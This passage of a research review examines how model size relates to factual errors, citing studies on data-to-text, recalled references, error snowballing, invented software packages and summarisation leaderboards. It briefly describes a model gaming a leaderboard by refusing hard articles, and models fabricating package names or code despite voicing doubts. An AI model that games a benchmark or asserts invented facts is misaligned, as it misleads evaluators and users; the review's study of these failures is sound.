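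The models' texts were also much longer than the human ones. English texts written from the same triples averaged 191 words for the human writer, 185 for FORGe, 279 for GPT-4.1 and 315 for Claude. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for something like a short article or report, although it also forbade outside information.

These results don't isolate the effect of size. Osuji and colleagues class the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as very large and the 70-billion-parameter Llama as smaller, so the better group includes a model less than half the size of one in the worse group. Claude also judged its own texts. Osuji and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured text from language models, because the judges rated it as more fluent and grammatical than the human writing.

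### When more than size changes

Error rates often differ more between model families than within them. In Eida and colleagues' human check, 8% of GPT-OSS 20B's statements were false, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model has more than three times as many parameters. Unlike the Llama models, GPT-OSS models reason before they answer. The two families also differ in training data and design, and Eida and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

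Training can also make up for a large difference in size within one family. In the Wikidata comparison, one 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned from a fine-tuned teacher model (distillation) made 0.36 errors per text, slightly fewer than the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model's 0.38. A newer generation of models isn't always an improvement. Dubanowska and colleagues report unsupported statements in 88% of Llama 3 8B's Yelp descriptions, about the same as for the smallest Llama 2 model. Only 22% of its news summaries contained them, less than half the older model's rate.

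A comparison of diffusion models with older models varies even more factors at once. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and fills in the words over several passes. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) compared two diffusion models, MDLM and LLaDA, with the older left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The models described highlighted cells from ToTTo tables, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt. An entailment score from 0 to 1 estimated how well the table supported each description, and BLEU measured how much the description overlapped with the reference text.

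| Model | Parameters | Entailment, no examples | Entailment, five examples | BLEU, no examples | BLEU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.52 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| MDLM | 0.6 billion | 0.27 | 0.22 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.44 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 0.78 | 0.52 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| LLaDA with QLoRA | 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.53 | 12.1 | 23.9 |

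The table best supported the output of LLaDA, the largest model, but the other models didn't rank by size. GPT-2, the smallest, came second among the models without fine-tuning. LLaDA is also newer than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and, unlike them, was instruction-tuned, so its lead can't be attributed to either size or diffusion.

People checked 30 descriptions from each model, all generated with three examples in the prompt. They judged 47% of LLaDA's descriptions faithful, 27% of those from a version of LLaDA fine-tuned with QLoRA, and none of those from GPT-2 or GPT-Neo. The drop after fine-tuning is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning made LLaDA less faithful.

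The examples in the prompt brought LLaDA's descriptions closer to the reference texts but further from the tables, likely because some reference texts state facts missing from their tables (source-reference divergence). In one case, the highlighted cells give the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn, but no performer. The reference text names Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the part, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. If the examples in a prompt name performers missing from their tables, a model can learn to supply a name even though its parameters never change.

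## Do larger models make fewer factual errors in other tasks?

A model that describes a table is given the facts in its input. In many other tasks it must recall them from memory, so extra parameters could help more directly by letting it store more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold 20 million facts of 100 bits each, and a 10-billion-parameter model could hold 200 million.

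Factual errors depend on more than how much a model can store. A model learns a fact more reliably when the fact appears often in its training data, so even a very large model may not learn rare ones. It may also give an answer it hasn't learned instead of declining. Suppose a small model answers 30% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, while a large one answers 60% correctly and gives wrong answers to 90% of the rest. The small model is wrong on 35% of all questions and the large one on 36%, although the large one answers twice as many correctly.

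When the request includes the facts, it matters much less how many facts the model can store or how often they appeared in its training data. The model has to find the right item, keep track of what belongs to what, and restate it without adding anything. If the source is short, a small model may already do this well, so a larger one may improve on it only slightly.

### Facts recalled from training

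In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled which facts their models saw. They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on triples of a subject, predicate and object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. They gave each model a subject and predicate and had it supply the object. They counted an answer as an error if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the training data.

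With a fixed set of triples, larger models made fewer errors, as did models trained for longer. But when Hron and colleagues enlarged the set from about 6.5 million triples to 65 million, models of the same size made more errors. Every triple was a new fact, so the larger set gave the models more to memorise. Their loss also rose, whereas under the usual scaling law for text, more data lowers loss.

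The models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to their lowest error rates. The largest and longest-trained model still got wrong about 5% of the facts it had seen when it sampled its answers at random. That fell to about 1.5% with greedy decoding, so most of those errors came from random sampling rather than missing knowledge. But with greedy decoding, the model also gave fewer of the right answers when a question had several, such as the tracks on an album.

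Smith and colleagues tested models that people actually use. They asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. A program compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online databases, and a language model judged its relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted this S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

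quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a research database, and is a proxy for how often the topic appeared in the training data. The formula gives these values for the rarest topic and one of the most common.

| Parameters | Predicted quality, 32 works | Predicted quality, 1.2 million works |
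|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Size has a large effect in this fit. Ten times as many parameters improve quality as much as about 1,600 times as many works on a topic. The gains also continue far beyond the 3 to 4 billion parameters at which Mahapatra and colleagues' curves for data-to-text generation level off. Near the top of the sigmoid, the shortfall from perfect quality shrinks toward zero as a power law, P^(−0.64), so each doubling of size removes 36% of it.

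Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid to match a theory of how models store facts. In this theory, a model learns more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A larger model has more directions, which reduces the interference, and a fact that appears more often leaves a stronger signal. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this theory but don't rule out others, because a straight line fit almost as well. When Smith and colleagues varied how much credit a partly relevant reference received, the sigmoid explained 50% to 61% of the variation in quality and a straight line explained 48% to 57%.

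The references are better evidence that larger models recall rarer facts. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The checking program could verify only 22 of the 215 references from the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were to the same 1971 book, listed with different years.

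The effect of topic frequency is harder to interpret, because a topic with more published works also has more right answers. To list ten real references on a topic with 32 works, a model must recall almost a third of them. Training also matters, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23. Because the prompt required ten references and forbade any commentary, the test measured what the models could recall but not whether they would indicate when they lacked an answer.

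DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, but both figures are rough because they lie far outside the tested range. For facts this rare, giving the model a source is far more practical than making it larger.

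### Do errors multiply in long answers?

In a long answer, an early mistake can lead to later ones, because the model builds on what it has already written. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that larger models know more but that their errors snowball faster. Eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families wrote biographies and answered open questions from memory. A Claude model then split the answers into claims and searched the web to label each one supported or unsupported.

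Chakrabarti's first measure concerns position. He fitted a logistic curve to the chance that a claim is unsupported, from the start of an answer to its end, and defined degradation as:

degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

On biographies, degradation rose from 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline figure of a 39-fold increase comes from this comparison.

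Most of that increase comes from dividing by the starting error rate. The smaller model started at 90.1%, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11% even if every claim at the end had been false. The larger model started at 13.8%, so its error rate could rise much further. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for an error rate p, have no upper limit. Between the start and end of an answer, they rose by 0.82 for the smaller model and 1.65 for the larger one, so by this measure the effect was twice as large in the larger model, not 39 times. In the other two families, the log-odds rose less in the largest model than in the smallest, by 1.23 compared with 1.89 in Llama and 0.32 compared with 1.17 in OLMo.

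The open questions, from the LongFact++ set, produced more data. The table shows the results for Qwen3. The error rate at the end is calculated from the other figures.

| Parameters | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Degradation | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 14% | 0.40 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 49% | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 87% | 1.00 |
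| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 82% | 0.81 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 153% | 1.14 |

Each larger model made fewer errors than the next smaller one, both at the start and at the end of its answers. The 32-billion-parameter model was about as accurate at the end as the 4-billion one was at the start. Measured in log-odds, accuracy appears to drop more sharply from the start to the end of an answer in larger models, but most of this change with size occurs below 4 billion parameters. On these questions, the drop was also sharper in the largest Llama and OLMo models than in the smallest.

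The second measure compares the chance of an error after an unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one. Chakrabarti repeated the calculation using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to avoid comparing topics on which a model is usually accurate with topics on which it isn't.

| Qwen3 model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
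|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio of the error rate after a mistake to the error rate after a supported claim rises steadily with model size, but the difference between the two rates hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The odds ratio also changes little over that range, from 2.3 to 2.4. The ratio of the error rates keeps growing mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. Even right after a mistake, the 8-billion-parameter model is less likely than the smallest model to make another.

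It is also unclear how often one error causes the next. If a scientist's early career is well documented and her later years are obscure, a model may make two false claims in a row about the later years because its training data contained little about them. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong doesn't rule this out. This could also explain the effect of position, since a biography usually starts with the best-known facts.

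Chakrabarti tested causation experimentally by running a larger model alongside a smaller one from the same family. A program detected points where the larger model gave a high probability to a word that the smaller one rated lower. At those points, it adjusted the smaller model's probabilities so that the gap between the two models varied less from word to word, while the average gap stayed the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models.

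So the choice of words at a few points affects what follows. But the program used the larger model's probabilities to decide which words to suppress, so it could have helped the smaller model directly as well as by preventing a chain of errors. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes the reductions as an upper limit. A more direct test would replace a false claim in an unfinished answer with a true one, let the model continue, and compare the benefit across model sizes.

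Hron and colleagues found that a larger model's errors were harder to detect, as measured by the area under a precision-recall curve. But that area also tends to shrink when errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the apparent drop in detectability may therefore come from the larger models making fewer errors.

### Code for things that do not exist

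Some requests have no correct answer, and the model has to recognise that. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such programming requests and gave them to 17 models that anyone can download. Some were theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible-sounding package (reusable code shared through a public registry) that nobody had published. The table shows the share of responses that contained fabricated code or claims.

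| Size of model | All requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Some of the nonexistent software consisted of JavaScript and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, answered all 22 requests about these packages as if they existed. When asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", for example, it gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the package's name.

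The columns may differ because these are partly tests of memory. Textbooks repeatedly explain why certain algorithms are impossible, so a larger model has plenty of chances to learn it. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist, so to be sure of that, a model would have to know every real name, and the main JavaScript registry had almost 3.4 million in January 2025. The models caught misspelled names of real packages far more easily, with a fabrication rate of 14%.

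Errors also depend partly on how readily a model guesses. In 19% of the fabricated responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that had a solution. Fabrication was 21 percentage points more common when a request was worded as one for internal documentation than when it was worded as a casual or beginner's question.

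Comparing models by size group doesn't isolate the effect of size well, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues consider the two gpt-oss models the cleanest comparison, since they share a training recipe. Each fabricated on 46% of all requests. The larger one fabricated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent software (80% against 79%).

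That tie is weaker evidence against size than it looks, because both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model has 117 billion parameters in total and the smaller has 21 billion, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion per token. Qwen2.5-Coder, which uses all its parameters, improved from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. It isn't settled whether the total or the per-token count matters, though in Smith and colleagues' test of recall, quality followed the total.

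Models also invent packages when nobody has suggested a false name. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models coding tasks, most of them ordinary, and checked every package in the resulting code against the registries. Models with 70 billion parameters or more invented fewer packages overall, and the relation with size was statistically significant (p = 0.00028). But only four models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama 3.1 70B.

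| Model | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.4% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| Dracarys, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 20.4% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

The figures are the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. Llama did worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion in two of the three languages. Additional training by other companies cut the Python rate from 25.9% to under 5% without adding parameters.

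In data-to-text generation, a model should repeat an unfamiliar name from a table because the table is the authority, whereas Dasu and colleagues' requests require it to treat an unfamiliar package name as possibly wrong. A model that became more likely to accept names in its input could therefore get better at data-to-text generation and worse at handling these requests.

### Summaries of supplied documents

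Summarising is closer to describing data, since the model has to restate a source. RAGTruth found fewer errors in summaries from larger Llama 2 models, and the same trend appears at smaller sizes in a newer family, Qwen2.5. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) measured the faithfulness of summaries from four Qwen2.5 models on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after training them to prefer accurate summaries over ones with deliberately inserted errors.

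| Parameters | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement came by 3 billion parameters, similar to what Mahapatra and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to describe data. Four data points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, though, and scores this close to 1 have to level off. Size mattered more than the extra training here, since the smallest model scored lower with that training than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did without it.

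Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranked models by how often their summaries contained unsupported statements. In an April 2025 copy, Qwen3 had a rate of 2.7% at 4 billion parameters, 2.2% at 14 billion and 2.8% at 32 billion. Gemma 3 had a rate of 2.8% at 12 billion and 3.0% at 27 billion. The test used about 1,000 articles, so each rate has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. These results show no benefit from size above 4 billion parameters, but the test may have been too easy to reveal one.

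In late 2025, Vectara replaced the earlier test with a harder one of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and cheaper Gemini models, had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. The newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all reason before answering, were also above 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the best even though it has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek-R1, so the gap between them must come from training or from how the models generate their answers.

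Vectara's program scores each summary and counts the whole summary as faulty if the score is below 0.5, so a longer summary has more opportunities to fail. The rate also leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise, so a model could improve its ranking by refusing the hard ones. To guard against this, Vectara reports the share of articles each model answered, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95%.

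Vectara's own researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that trained detectors and language-model judges still struggle to identify unsupported statements. They also built FaithJudge, a language-model judge whose prompt includes human-annotated examples, to address this. Its rankings don't follow model size either. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 17.0% for Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, 16.4% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and 20.7% for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

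*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Google, December 2025) scores the same models separately on answers based on a supplied document (Grounding) and answers from memory (Parametric).

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro and presumably smaller, scored 32.5 points below Pro from memory but only 4.3 points below with a document. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the memory score rose by 13 points while the document score fell by 5. Among the eight highest-ranked models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.12, so a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

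The Grounding score reflects more than factual errors. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version, its judges also failed any response that didn't properly address the user's request, even if every statement in it was correct. So a score of 70 doesn't mean that 30% of the responses contained unsupported statements.

None of these leaderboards can show how factual errors vary with size among the leading commercial models, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts. Price and product names are only rough guides to size. Publishing the counts would help but wouldn't be enough, since the models also differ in training data, in how developers trained them to handle uncertainty and in whether they reason before answering. A proper test would need models of several sizes, trained in the same way and summarising the same documents.

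| Task | Source supplied? | Effect of larger size | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts from a training set of triples | No | Fewer errors with a fixed set of facts | Number of facts to learn |
| Recalling scholarly references | No | Better up to at least 405 billion parameters | Training data, and the number of right answers per topic |
| Long answers from memory | No | Fewer errors throughout, but often a larger relative rise within an answer | Lower starting error rate, and harder facts later in the answer |
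| Recognising impossible programming tasks | No | Far fewer fabrications | Larger models are also newer |
| Recognising nonexistent packages | No, and the request contains a false name | Somewhat fewer fabrications, but still very common | Model age and wording of the request |
| Choosing packages for ordinary code | No | Mixed | Additional training of the same base model |
| Summarising documents | Yes | Better among small models, unclear among large ones | Scoring method, training and undisclosed sizes |
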